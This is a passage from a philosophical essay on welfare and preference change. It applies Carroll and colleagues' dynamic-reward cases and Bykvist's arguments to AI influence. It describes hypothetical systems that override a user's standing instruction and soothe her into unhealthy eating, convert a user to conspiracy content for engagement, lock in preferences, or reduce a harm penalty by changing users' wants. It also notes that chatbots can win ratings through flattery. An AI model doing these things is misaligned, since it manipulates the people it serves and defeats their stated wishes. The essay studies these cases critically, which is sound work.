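# Judging welfare harm when influence changes what a person wants

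## Welfare, preferences and influence that changes them

When an influence changes what a person wants, it is hard to say whether it harmed them. People ordinarily judge that a purchase, a treatment or a piece of advice leaves someone worse off if it gives them less of what they prefer. That standard is no longer fixed once the preferences themselves change. Philosophers of well-being and welfare economists have long known this problem from cases of addiction, advertising and hardship. It has become a practical question in research on artificial intelligence (AI) because people now spend hours with systems that choose what they read or answer their questions, and those systems may change what their users want.

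*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the case of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request she makes for unhealthy food. However, the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore disregards her instruction and supports her routine of unhealthy eating. The example stipulates that Alice ends up really satisfied, and she approves of the influence that made her so. But when she gave the instruction, she would have found this outcome horrifying.

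Whether the assistant harmed Alice depends on which of her preferences we use to judge. When she gave the instruction, she ranked a life of guilt-free fast food below a life of dietary effort, so by that ranking the assistant has left her worse off, but by the ranking she holds at the end it has left her better off. More facts may not settle the question, since the earlier and later Alice could agree on everything that happened and still rank the outcomes differently. In a milder version of the case, Alice comes back some time later and asks for fast food, and one might well think the assistant should respect her current wishes. The full case is harder because the assistant helped produce those wishes.

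### Preference, welfare and harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that X is simply better than Y, and it is an evaluation rather than a belief about the facts. A preference also differs from a choice, since a person can prefer one lottery prize to another without ever being able to choose between them. Some economists nevertheless treat preferences as nothing more than patterns in what people choose. On that view, a lasting change in what Alice orders would itself be a change in her preferences, and one could not ask whether the assistant had changed her wants or only her conduct.

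Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. It is distinct from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of donating to a development charity, which may be morally good and good for the people it helps, though whether it is good for the giver is an open question. One can assess welfare at a moment or over a whole life, and for Alice the two assessments may differ, since her contentment comes early and any illness would come late.

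Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, Alice's new contentment makes her life go better, and any suffering her diet later brings makes it go worse. Preference-satisfaction theories, which philosophers more often call desire theories, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they feel nothing when they get it. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Health could go on such a list, in which case Alice may have lost something that her contentment does not restore. Preference-satisfaction theories owe much of their standing to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, and harder still to compare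 between people, so economists turned to preferences, which they hoped to infer from choices. AI researchers similarly often represent a person's preferences with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome.

Harm is a comparison. On a definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take from Richens and colleagues, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Write $W$ for a measure of how well a life goes, $L_1$ for Alice's life with the assistant's influence and $L_0$ for her life without it. The influence harmed her if and only if

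$$W(L_0) > W(L_1).$$

To apply this, one has to specify $L_0$. A sensible baseline is the course Alice's life and preferences would have taken without the influence. Holding her fixed as she was at the start is simpler but less sensible, because any significant change in her would then look like a harm. People change without being manipulated, often for the better, as when a news recommender brings a reader's beliefs up to date. If Alice's resolve would have faded within a month anyway, the assistant harmed her less than it seems. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the influence, so they have to estimate it.

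Even with a perfect estimate of the baseline, one still has to specify $W$. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, $W$ needs a subscript to show which preferences it applies. In Alice's case, $W_{\text{before}}(L_0) > W_{\text{before}}(L_1)$, but $W_{\text{after}}(L_1) > W_{\text{after}}(L_0)$. The definition of harm does not specify which subscript to use.

### Preference shifts and changes that resemble them

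A preference shift occurs when an influence changes what a person wants. From the outside, it can look just like a change of belief or behaviour, or a passing urge.

Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities may stop buying it if she stops believing this, though she wants healthy teeth as much as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as preference change, but distinguishes it from "valuational" change, in which the basic evaluations themselves change, as they may when someone tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better. A preference shift in the strict sense is a valuational change. Behaviour can also change without either kind of preference change. Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe viewers who keep watching a long video series because of the time they have already put into it, not out of genuine interest.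 Urges are different again. A hungry person passing a bakery badly wants a pastry, and after lunch does not. Bodily states such as blood sugar affect what people choose, and theorists can model the resulting urges as preferences of a kind, but the urge passes without changing her view of how she wants to eat.

These distinctions are easier to draw in examples than in data. The economists Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices, income and information, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. Economists largely stopped studying preference change afterwards.

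Alice's case is ambiguous on this point. "Soothing her concerns" might mean persuading her that fast food is safer than it is. She would then hold a false belief, and would have an ordinary complaint of deception once she learned the truth. Or it might mean that she still knows the risks but no longer minds them. Carroll and colleagues do not separate the two readings, because their formal model combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". The second reading is the hard one, because giving her the facts would not restore her old concerns.

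### How a recommender or a chatbot can shift preferences

A recommender selects and ranks the items a user sees, such as videos, posts or news. Its developers usually train it to increase engagement, which they measure in clicks or watch time. If they use reinforcement learning, training adjusts the system towards whatever actions earn the most reward over many steps. What a user clicks tomorrow depends partly on how today's items affect her. A sequence of items that makes her easier to engage therefore earns more reward than one that leaves her unchanged, and training can favour it even if no engineer intended this.

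In the same paper as Alice's case, Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy content but would come to want it if the system exposed him to it. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still rates it by his old preferences. Each later one scores +100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. The total is −100 after one step, zero after two and positive from the third on, so a system that maximises Bob's total ratings over three or more steps does best by converting him.

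*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a milder example. A recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment may serve more and more short, fast, highly stimulating items, and over time the user's attention span may shorten and she may engage less with long-form material. Her clicks alone would not be enough to tell whether she now wants long articles less or merely finds them harder to finish.

Chatbots can come to influence people in another way. Developers commonly train them on human feedback. People compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Because people rate an answer after reading it, the answer can earn a high rating by influencing their judgment through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward information. Chatbots also learn from text written by people, and can reproduce the manipulative techniques that some of it contains.

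A chatbot can also influence preferences by keeping them from changing. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, developers fit a therapy chatbot to the current preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, we can expect the chatbot to encourage them, even if he would eventually have questioned them. If the encouragement works, Charlie's preferences stay the same, but the chatbot has still greatly influenced them, because they would have changed without it.

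All of this concerns what training rewards. A system may fail to act on such an incentive because it lacks the data, training or capacity, and whether the systems in use actually shift preferences would have to be measured.

### Harm to interests and harm to autonomy

The earlier Alice might well have called the assistant manipulative. Whether she would be right depends on what manipulation is. Researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Part of that disagreement is about welfare.

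One view ties manipulation to the person's interests. In its strictest form, an influence is manipulative only if it leaves the person worse off. The philosopher Anne Barnhill comes close to this view, defining manipulation as influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against that person's self-interest. Few philosophers, if any, make the further claim that manipulation is wrong only because it harms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Manipulation can benefit its target. A friend might use it to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner, and one can think the friend right to do so while wishing for a more honest way.

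Another view focuses on autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes this view and defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or degrading their capacity to reason. The definition concerns how the influence works, so one could apply it to Alice's assistant without first deciding whether she is worse off. Against this view, Sarah Buss argues that manipulation typically leaves the target to make her own choice and so does not take away her autonomy. Even if the definition is sound and the soothing bypassed Alice's reasoning, this would establish that the assistant wronged her, or at least that its influence was objectionable, but not whether her life now goes better or worse. Someone persuaded by honest argument to live differently may also be worse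 off.

The interest-based view cannot postpone the question of welfare, and it needs a measure of interests that the influence has not altered. If Alice's interests are measured by what she now wants, the test is circular, because the assistant has served those interests and would have served them better by changing her more thoroughly. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly warns that engagement or purchases in a market do not by themselves show that people are better off when an AI system can alter their preferences.

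Many familiar complaints about technology concern people who still want something else, which makes it easy to overlook cases where the technology has changed what they want. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI law, describes platforms whose design keeps users there when they want to leave. The harm may be as slight as a load of laundry left undone, but over time it can add up to years of mindless scrolling. We can judge this harm by the users' own preferences, because they wanted to leave. If the platform had also made them want to scroll, they would have lost the same years, but none of their present preferences would count against the loss.

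### The candidate standards

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several ways to supply the missing measure. For Alice they come to this:

- The before-standard judges the influence by the preferences she held when she asked for help.
- The after-standard judges it by the preferences she holds as a result of it.
- A standard of formation gives her new preferences weight only if she came to hold them in an acceptable way.
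- The idealised standard judges the influence by what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well.
- A standard independent of preferences judges it by how her life feels to her, or by goods such as health, whatever she happens to want.
- A combined standard weighs several of these standpoints together, or accepts the influence only where they agree.

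## Why a preference-based test of harm becomes circular

On a preference-satisfaction theory, the measure $W$ in the definition of harm is the person's own utility function, $U$, which assigns a higher number to whatever she ranks higher. An influence then harms her if and only if

$$U(\text{outcome with the influence}) < U(\text{outcome without it}).$$

The test uses the same $U$ to rate both outcomes. This works for most harms. A surgeon who damages a patient's hand, for example, does not usually change how much the patient wants to use it, so one function can rate both outcomes. But when the influence changes the preferences themselves, as in Alice's case, there is no single function to start from.

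### What formal definitions of harm take as given

Researchers who define harm mathematically have put most of their effort into a different part of the formula, the outcome without the influence. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, yet doctors favour the treatment that never kills, because some of the patients who die from the other one would have lived if left alone. Survival rates cannot show this difference. One has to know what would have happened to the same patients under some default action, here no treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore define the harm of an action $a$, in circumstances $x$ and with outcome $y$, as

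$$h(a,x,y)=\int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced. The formula averages over those outcomes and counts only those where the person would have done better. If $U$ is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for the safe treatment and 0.1 for the lethal one.

The two terms inside the brackets share $x$ and $U$ but differ in the action and the outcome. The circumstances $x$ are the same in both because $x$ by definition contains only what the action cannot affect. $U$ has no such restriction, since it represents the user's preferences, which an action may well affect.

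*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a more elaborate account of causation. It describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp which rebels were about to attack anyway. The refugees would have died in either case, so a simple comparison of outcomes shows no harm, though the drone plainly seems to have harmed them. Beckers and colleagues say that an event harms someone if it causes the utility of the outcome to fall below a default utility. People may disagree about the default, which they consider a strength of the definition. For example, two people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may have different defaults in mind.

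Like the formula of Richens and colleagues, this definition works once someone has supplied a utility for each outcome. The earlier and the later Alice disagree about those utilities, not about the default.

### Bob's three verdicts

AI researchers commonly describe a system's choices with a Markov decision process, in which the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and one reward function scores each step. In the dynamic-reward version by Carroll and colleagues, the person may be in any of a set of cognitive states, written $\theta$, each with its own reward function $R_\theta$. The same step can therefore score differently under different values of $\theta$. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action is best under every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

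In the case of Bob and the conspiracy content, Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the system either shows him the content, which leaves him influenced, or does nothing, which leaves him natural. The natural Bob scores an exposure at −100, even in a future where he has become a conspiracy theorist. The influenced Bob scores it at +100, even in a future where he has stopped being one. Doing nothing scores +10 by the natural preferences and −100 by the influenced ones. These last two numbers come from a second case, about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. Over three steps, starting from the natural Bob, the totals are as follows.

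| Preferences used to judge | System shows the content three times | System does nothing three times | Verdict on the influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (natural) | −100 −100 −100 = −300 | +10 +10 +10 = +30 | Harm |
| Later (influenced) | +100 +100 +100 = +300 | −100 −100 −100 = −300 | Benefit |
| Those held at each step | −100 +100 +100 = +100 | +10 +10 +10 = +30 | Benefit |

Scoring each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step makes the verdict depend on how long the system continues, though it can seem a fair compromise because each version of Bob rates only the part of the life he lives through. Over two steps, doing nothing scores higher, so the influence counts as a harm. Over three, the influence counts as a benefit, and the benefit grows with each further step in which the system feeds the converted Bob.

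This way of scoring also treats the natural Bob's −100 and the influenced Bob's +100 as if they were on the same scale. The other two rows don't require this comparison because each uses only one Bob's ratings. A defender might say that if the natural Bob truly minded, he would have scored the first exposure low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the natural Bob could lower his again, without end.

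A more technical repair is to make Bob's cognitive state part of the outcome. "Conspiracy content seen by a Bob who wants it" and "conspiracy content seen by a Bob who does not" would then be different outcomes, and one function could rate both. On one reading, this means scoring each step by the preferences Bob holds at the time, as in the last row of the table. On any other reading, it leaves open whose preferences should rate the combinations. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary model with one fixed reward function can reproduce any given rule for scoring entire histories. The construction stores the whole history in the state, gives zero reward until the last step and gives the full score there. A fixed $U$ can therefore always be built, but someone must first decide how to weigh the two Bobs.

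### The same numbers under another story

In the trainer case, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or leave her alone. While she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and being left alone scores +10. Once she is energised, a nudge scores +100 and being left alone scores −100, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she will be tired and won't want it. The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, but here the influence can look like a benefit to her.

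If one ought to side with the natural Bob and with the energised Diana, then no rule based on the numbers alone can be right about both, because it has to give the same verdict in the two cases. Carroll and colleagues put the argument in this conditional form. They mark converting Bob as undesirable but nudging Diana as hard to assess, since she may rightly not want to be bothered. Someone who would leave both of them alone, out of respect for what they want now, can reject the supposition and therefore the argument.

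Another reply is that the model leaves out what matters. Exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are presumably false, so a fuller description would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from real people. The reply also creates a problem for a preference-based test. If health and truth distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, the test no longer depends on preferences alone. If the difference is instead that Diana, even when tired, wishes she were someone who works out, the test relies on this further wish, which a system might also change.

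### Three circles

So far the test is only incomplete, because it lacks a function $U$. It becomes circular when we take $U$ from the preferences of the person being influenced. This can happen in three ways.

The simplest case of circularity is judging an influence by the preferences it produces. Suppose we judge each course of action by the preferences it leaves Bob with. Then even a single exposure scores +100, because he rates it as a convert, while doing nothing scores +10. The test therefore favours converting him from the first step. Asking him again later does not help, because a developer who surveys the converted Bob will find that he wants to stay as he is. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a multiple of the harm $h$ from whatever an AI system maximises, but the same circularity could undo this safeguard. If $h$ is calculated using the $U$ that the user holds afterwards,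 the system can reduce the penalty by changing what the user wants.

The test still classifies some influences as harmful. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. An AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, and his later preferences would count against that encouragement. But the test misses influences that change a person's wants to fit the result.

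The obvious way to correct a preference-based test of harm is to exclude preferences produced by manipulation, but some definitions of manipulation make the test circular. On Barnhill's account, for example, manipulation is influence that typically works against a person's interests. We would therefore need to know a person's interests to decide which of their preferences count. But on a preference-satisfaction theory, those interests depend on which preferences count.

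*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how advanced AI would affect the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under the theorem, ordinary trade can produce any Pareto-efficient allocation of goods, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, once a government has suitably redistributed wealth and provided that preferences and production meet certain mathematical conditions. In Perrier's account, the government announces prices and transfers, then makes the transfers, and then people trade. A lemma covers the case in which someone changes another person's preferences after the transfers but before the trading, altering which affordable goods she would rather have than her intended share. She then trades on different preferences from those used to set the prices. If she now prefers something else she can afford, the intended allocation is no longer her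 best choice, and the theorem no longer guarantees that trade will produce it. Economists have long dealt with side effects such as pollution, but Perrier observes that this kind of influence changes the preferences they use to evaluate welfare.

Perrier does not count a change of preference as manipulation if it comes from public information or from the person's own "admissible learning". If "admissible" means that the learning did not harm her, the definition is circular. The definition avoids this if "admissible" describes how she learned, for instance that no one bypassed her reasoning, but then the origin of a preference matters as well as its satisfaction.

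The theorem's guarantee also holds after a change in what a person wants, whatever its cause, if she can afford nothing she prefers to her intended share. It therefore holds even when someone persuades a poor household to be content with very little. This is not a mathematical error, because the theorem concerns whether trade reaches the planned allocation. But it means that the guarantee is no evidence that the persuasion was harmless.

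Appealing to preferences about preferences does not remove the circularity, because the system can change those too. Alice's original instruction was partly a meta-preference about which of her future wants the assistant should ignore. The dynamic-reward model captures such a wish only indirectly, through the scores a person gives to the system's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes from one reward function to another. That would describe Alice better, but the new scores would still depend on a cognitive state that the system can change. The converted Bob already wants to see conspiracy content even if he later loses his taste for it, and Alice ends up approving of the influence that changed her. The same thing can happen at the next level, to what Bob wants to want to want.

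Whether an influence has changed only what a person wants, or also what she wants to want, is a factual question. If she has come to want endless scrolling but still wishes she did not, we can judge the influence by that wish without circularity. Appealing to such meta-preferences fails only if the influence has changed them too.

### A contradiction even where the standpoints agree

In Bob's case the trouble comes from a disagreement between his earlier and later preferences. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives a proof that undermines the idea that the test is safe wherever the two agree.

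Bykvist compares whole possible lives, or "worlds", and assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each one, so his argument does not strictly concern change over time. To apply it to influence, let $w_1$ be a person's life without the influence and $w_2$ her life with it, and suppose the influence comes so early that she lives nearly all of $w_2$ with the preferences it gave her. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral.

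| | Her life in $w_1$ | Her life in $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in $w_1$ | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes in $w_2$ | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a companion chatbot makes its user feel warmer about life in general. Without the chatbot, she feels neutral about her life and dislikes the thought of living with the chatbot. With it, she is pleased with her life but still thinks life without the chatbot would have been better.

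Bykvist takes two principles that look harmless on a preference-based view:

- World-Bound Well-Being: a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
- Dominance: if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the preferred life is better for her.

In $w_1$ she is neutral about her life, so by World-Bound Well-Being that life is not good for her. In $w_2$ she favours her life, at 6, so that life is good for her. A life that is not good for someone cannot be better for her than one that is, so her life in $w_1$ is not better than her life in $w_2$. But she prefers the life in $w_1$ in both worlds, by 0 to −2 in $w_1$ and by 8 to 6 in $w_2$, so by Dominance her life in $w_1$ is better, which is a contradiction.

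The proof uses only the signs of the numbers and their order within each row. Unlike the running total for Bob, it does not require comparing how strongly she feels in one life with how strongly she feels in the other. It also assumes that all the preferences are already rational and autonomous, so screening out manipulated preferences would not remove the contradiction if the remaining ones still form such a grid. The problem also extends beyond preference-satisfaction theories. Some philosophers hold that a life goes well if it is both worthwhile and endorsed by the person living it. They face the same problem if they let preferences decide between equally worthwhile lives.

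Many economists would give up World-Bound Well-Being, because they work only with rankings and don't need the claim that a life is good in itself. Bykvist raises two problems for them. In one of his cases, a person is indifferent between two lives whichever she leads. If she led the first, she would detest both (−20 each), and if she led the second, she would love both (+20 each). Rankings alone imply that neither life is better for her, which he finds absurd. On this view, an influence that made someone miserable about everything without changing her rankings would not harm her.

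His other problem is a cycle. Take three possible lives and suppose that the person would rank them as follows:

| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $w_3$, $w_1$, $w_2$ |
| $w_2$ | $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $w_2$, $w_3$, $w_1$ |

She would prefer $w_1$ to $w_2$ whichever of the two she led, so by Dominance $w_1$ is better for her than $w_2$. By the same reasoning, $w_2$ is better than $w_3$, and $w_3$ is better than $w_1$. Each of her rankings is consistent on its own. Philosophers dispute whether "better" can run in a circle, but such an ordering is useless as a guide to action because every option is worse than some other. A system that could move her between these lives might take her from $w_2$ to $w_1$, then to $w_3$, and then back to $w_2$, and she would approve of every move both before and after it.

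### What each standard gives up

The before-standard uses the top row of the two-life grid for both lives. This restores a single fixed $U$, so the harm formula works again and never conflicts with Dominance. But it violates World-Bound Well-Being, because the life with the chatbot scores −2 and so counts as bad for the user, although she is pleased with it while living it.

The after-standard comes in two forms. One rates both lives by the preferences that actually result. It also gives up World-Bound Well-Being, and it can make the answer depend on what happens. If the system converts Bob, the conversion was good for him, but if it leaves him alone, that was good for him too, so a system deciding what to do would get no guidance. The other form, which is Bykvist's own solution, rates each life by the attitudes of the person leading it, here 0 against 6. It therefore keeps World-Bound Well-Being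 but gives up Dominance.

Under tests of how a preference came about, a preference no longer counts simply because someone has it. These tests can rule out a row of the grid, but if both rows pass, the contradiction remains. The idealised standard replaces actual preferences with fully informed ones. This helps only if the fully informed versions of her in the two lives would agree, and Bykvist sees little reason to expect that, because what people want when they have all the facts still depends on their character. Standards that do not rest on preferences do without both principles and do not need $U$.

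One way to combine the two standpoints is to average them, which gives 4 for the life without the chatbot and 2 for the life with it. This again violates World-Bound Well-Being, because the life without it now counts as good even though she would be neutral about it while leading it. Averaging also assumes that the numbers in the two rows share a scale. Accepting an influence only if it is acceptable from both standpoints keeps Dominance but gives no verdict on Bob. With three possible lives, this rule does not prevent the cycle unless all three versions of the person are consulted about every pair. One version always disagrees, so no pair would then get a verdict.

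## Judging by the preferences held before the influence

The before-standard takes the preferences a person held when the influence began and applies them to everything that happens afterwards. By this standard, Alice's assistant harmed her, whatever she now thinks of it, and Bob's conversion was bad for him, however much he enjoys the conspiracy content.

### Why the earlier preferences might have authority

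If an influencer can change the preferences it is judged by, it can always satisfy them. Alice's wish to eat well may have come from her doctor or from a bad year with her health, but it did not come from the assistant, so we can use it to judge what the assistant does. This works even if her earlier preferences were unwise or shaped by other outside influences, as long as the assistant did not produce them.

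Consent also has to come before the influence. If the developers had asked Alice for permission to make her stop worrying about her health, she would have refused, based on the preferences she had at the time. Her later approval can't replace that permission, because it results from the change she would have refused. A change can still count as a benefit under the before-standard. Someone who enters therapy to lose a fear of flying wants to be changed, so a successful treatment is a benefit by their earlier preferences.

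Some preferences lapse when the person stops holding them. A person who plans to have lunch at noon usually wants it only if she is still hungry then. Other preferences are meant to apply even if the person later loses them. Bykvist, for example, wants to be honest and healthy in future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy. He uses the example against the proposal that full information would bring a person's possible selves into agreement, but it also supports the before-standard. Alice's instruction expressed a preference of this second kind. She gave it for exactly the situation in which she had stopped wanting to eat well, so her change of mind does not excuse the assistant from following it.

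The classic comparison is with Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Most people think the crew should obey the earlier order. The economist Robert Strotz described in 1955 how people who expect to abandon a plan can bind themselves to it in advance, and Thomas Schelling later wrote about people who need help enforcing rules on themselves. An AI assistant could be good at providing this help because, as Carroll and colleagues observe, it can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the person cannot switch it off.

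But Ulysses is an easier case than Alice. Once the ship has passed the Sirens, he is glad he was tied up, so his preferences before and after agree, and only the ones he briefly held in between differ, whereas Alice's new preferences last. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the economics of self-control mostly deals with cases such as smoking, where the desirable course is clear. Ulysses also ordered his crew to keep him tied up. Most people who use a recommender have never asked anyone to hold them to their present tastes, but the before-standard would do so anyway.

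Parfit (1973) gives a further reason for doubt in *Later selves and moral principles*. He holds that personal identity consists in psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees, and that past commitments bind a person less when she is less psychologically connected to her earlier self. If so, Alice's instruction loses force as she changes. An assistant that changed her enough would free itself from the instruction and regain the advantage that the before-standard was supposed to deny it. One could reply that the instruction loses force only if someone other than the assistant caused the change. That seems morally right to me, but the standard would then depend on the cause of the change as well as the earlier preference.

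### Scoring every step by the preferences at time zero

Carroll and colleagues call the formal version of this standard the initial-reward objective. A system that follows it maximises the expected value of

$$U_{\text{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action and $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the start. Developers may adopt this objective without meaning to. If they first learn what a user wants and then train a system to satisfy those wants over a long simulated interaction, they are in effect scoring every step by $R_{\theta_0}$.

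The objective seems to remove any incentive to change people, because no later $\theta$ appears in the formula. If a system changed only what Bob wants, his running total of ratings would rise, since he would now like what he sees, but $U_{\text{IR}}$ would stay the same.

This shows only that the system gains nothing from the change itself. It might still change a person as a means to something else, or as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues give an example, which they admit is implausible, of a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can raise his aim to three units by making him anxious about dehydration, and he will then drink two. By his original preferences this is a complete success, and his score rises from −1 to 0. By his new preferences he is anxious and still falling short, and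 he scores the same intake at −5.

### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts. With the same reward numbers, three exposures now score +300 and leaving him alone scores −300, so the system keeps showing him the content. If he lost his taste for it, the system would expose him again and bring the taste back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term from discussions of "value lock-in", in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society. The before-standard does no better as a test of harm here, because under it a system would harm Bob by letting him drift back to his old views.

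A system can also lock in someone's existing preferences by keeping her from trying things. In a case that Carroll and colleagues base on the cooking game *Overcooked*, a robot helps a human player who cares about the score and about which jobs she does. Doing a job makes her like it more. At the start, she only likes delivering plates of soup. On her way across the kitchen, she could drop an onion in a pot, which would take almost no extra effort and raise the score. But doing this once would move her tastes halfway towards onion work, and she would then deliver fewer plates. A robot that judges everything by her initial tastes would therefore stop her from putting the onion in the pot.

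Asking people again at intervals would not free Bob, who wants to stay as he is. It would also reset the standard each time, so that whatever the last version of the system did to him would become part of the "before" for the next version. Going back instead to the preferences Bob had before any recommender reached him would remove the recommenders' influence, but not that of his friends, his family and a good deal of advertising. Going back far enough to escape those influences too would mean relying on the preferences he had as a small child. At some point one has to decide which influences discredit a preference, and choosing a date doesn't settle that question.

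### Derek the poet and the weight of past desires

Besides locking in a person's preferences, maximising the initial-reward objective can change a person into someone who hates the result. In the poet case, a system with this objective motivates the man, whom Carroll and colleagues name Derek, to pursue his ambition. Once he is a poet, he would rate each further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because he wanted this at time zero. After a hundred such steps, his own ratings would total −1,000, yet the outcome would still score well on the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues note that one can make such cases as bad as one likes.

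A defender could say that Derek knew what he was asking for. He wanted to be a poet even if it would not make him happy, and people sometimes choose callings that make them miserable. I think this justifies helping him become a poet, but not keeping him one. He accepted unhappiness in advance, but he now has a settled wish to stop, and the objective gives that wish no weight.

The system could instead recalculate at every step from what Derek wants at that step. It would then make him a poet and stop encouraging him once he hated it. Carroll and colleagues compare this version to Parfit's "present-aim theory", on which a person should act on her present aims without giving special weight to her future ones. This version avoids the worst outcome for Derek, but it abandons his earlier preferences as soon as the influence has changed them, which is when the before-standard was supposed to protect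 them.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which an ambition fades instead of turning into aversion. As a young man, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire, though he did not come to think poetry less worthwhile. It is hard to believe that his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. If it does not, then a desire can be unconditional in Bykvist's sense and still give a person no reason to act once it is gone. That would weaken the argument from Alice's instruction.

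How the poet lost his ambition might matter, however. If he simply outgrew it, nobody has wronged him. If a company talked him out of it to sell him something else, the old ambition seems to give him grounds for complaint against the company, though it would be odd to conclude that he ought to start writing poems. Past desires therefore seem to matter more to what an influencer may do to someone than to how well that person's life is now going. This helps explain why the before-standard is so persuasive about the assistant's conduct and much less so about Derek's hundredth day as a poet.

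An objection from Bykvist bears directly on the second of these questions. He considers the view that a person's preferences in the actual world determine how good any possible life would be for her, however different her character would be in that life. He thinks this view loses one of the main attractions of a preference-based theory, which is that it adapts to the person it is about. This argument, too, is about possible lives, but it extends naturally to change over time, because the before-standard also uses one fixed set of preferences to judge the life of someone who may have become very different.

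A defender can reply that the standard is meant to be rigid, because one that adapts to the person also adapts to whoever changed her. I find that convincing for the first weeks after Alice's instruction. But if she had lived contentedly by her new preferences for thirty years, it would be much harder to still insist that her life was going badly because it didn't match what she wanted at the start.

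### Changes worth having

Much of the value of education and therapy lies in changing what people want. A good teacher may leave a pupil loving a subject she had hoped to drop. Judged by her earlier preferences, the hours she now spends on it are wasted, and more effective teaching leads to more wasted hours. Charlie's therapy chatbot has the opposite problem, because holding him to what he endorsed at the start can prevent the changes that make therapy valuable.

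The before-standard can accommodate some of this, because many patients and students want to be changed, and that wish is among their earlier preferences. But Charlie had no such wish, and people who do want to change cannot always judge the change in advance. A patient may enter therapy hoping to cope better with his job and come out wanting to leave it. Before therapy, he would have called this a failure, but it is not obvious that he was in a good position to judge then.

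### Replacing frozen preferences with a baseline

Since people's preferences would have changed anyway, the natural fix is to score each step by the baseline instead of the preferences at time zero. Carroll and colleagues define the baseline as the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states $\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}$ that results from an "inaction policy", $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. A system influences someone if its actions produce a different distribution.

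The natural-shifts objective scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

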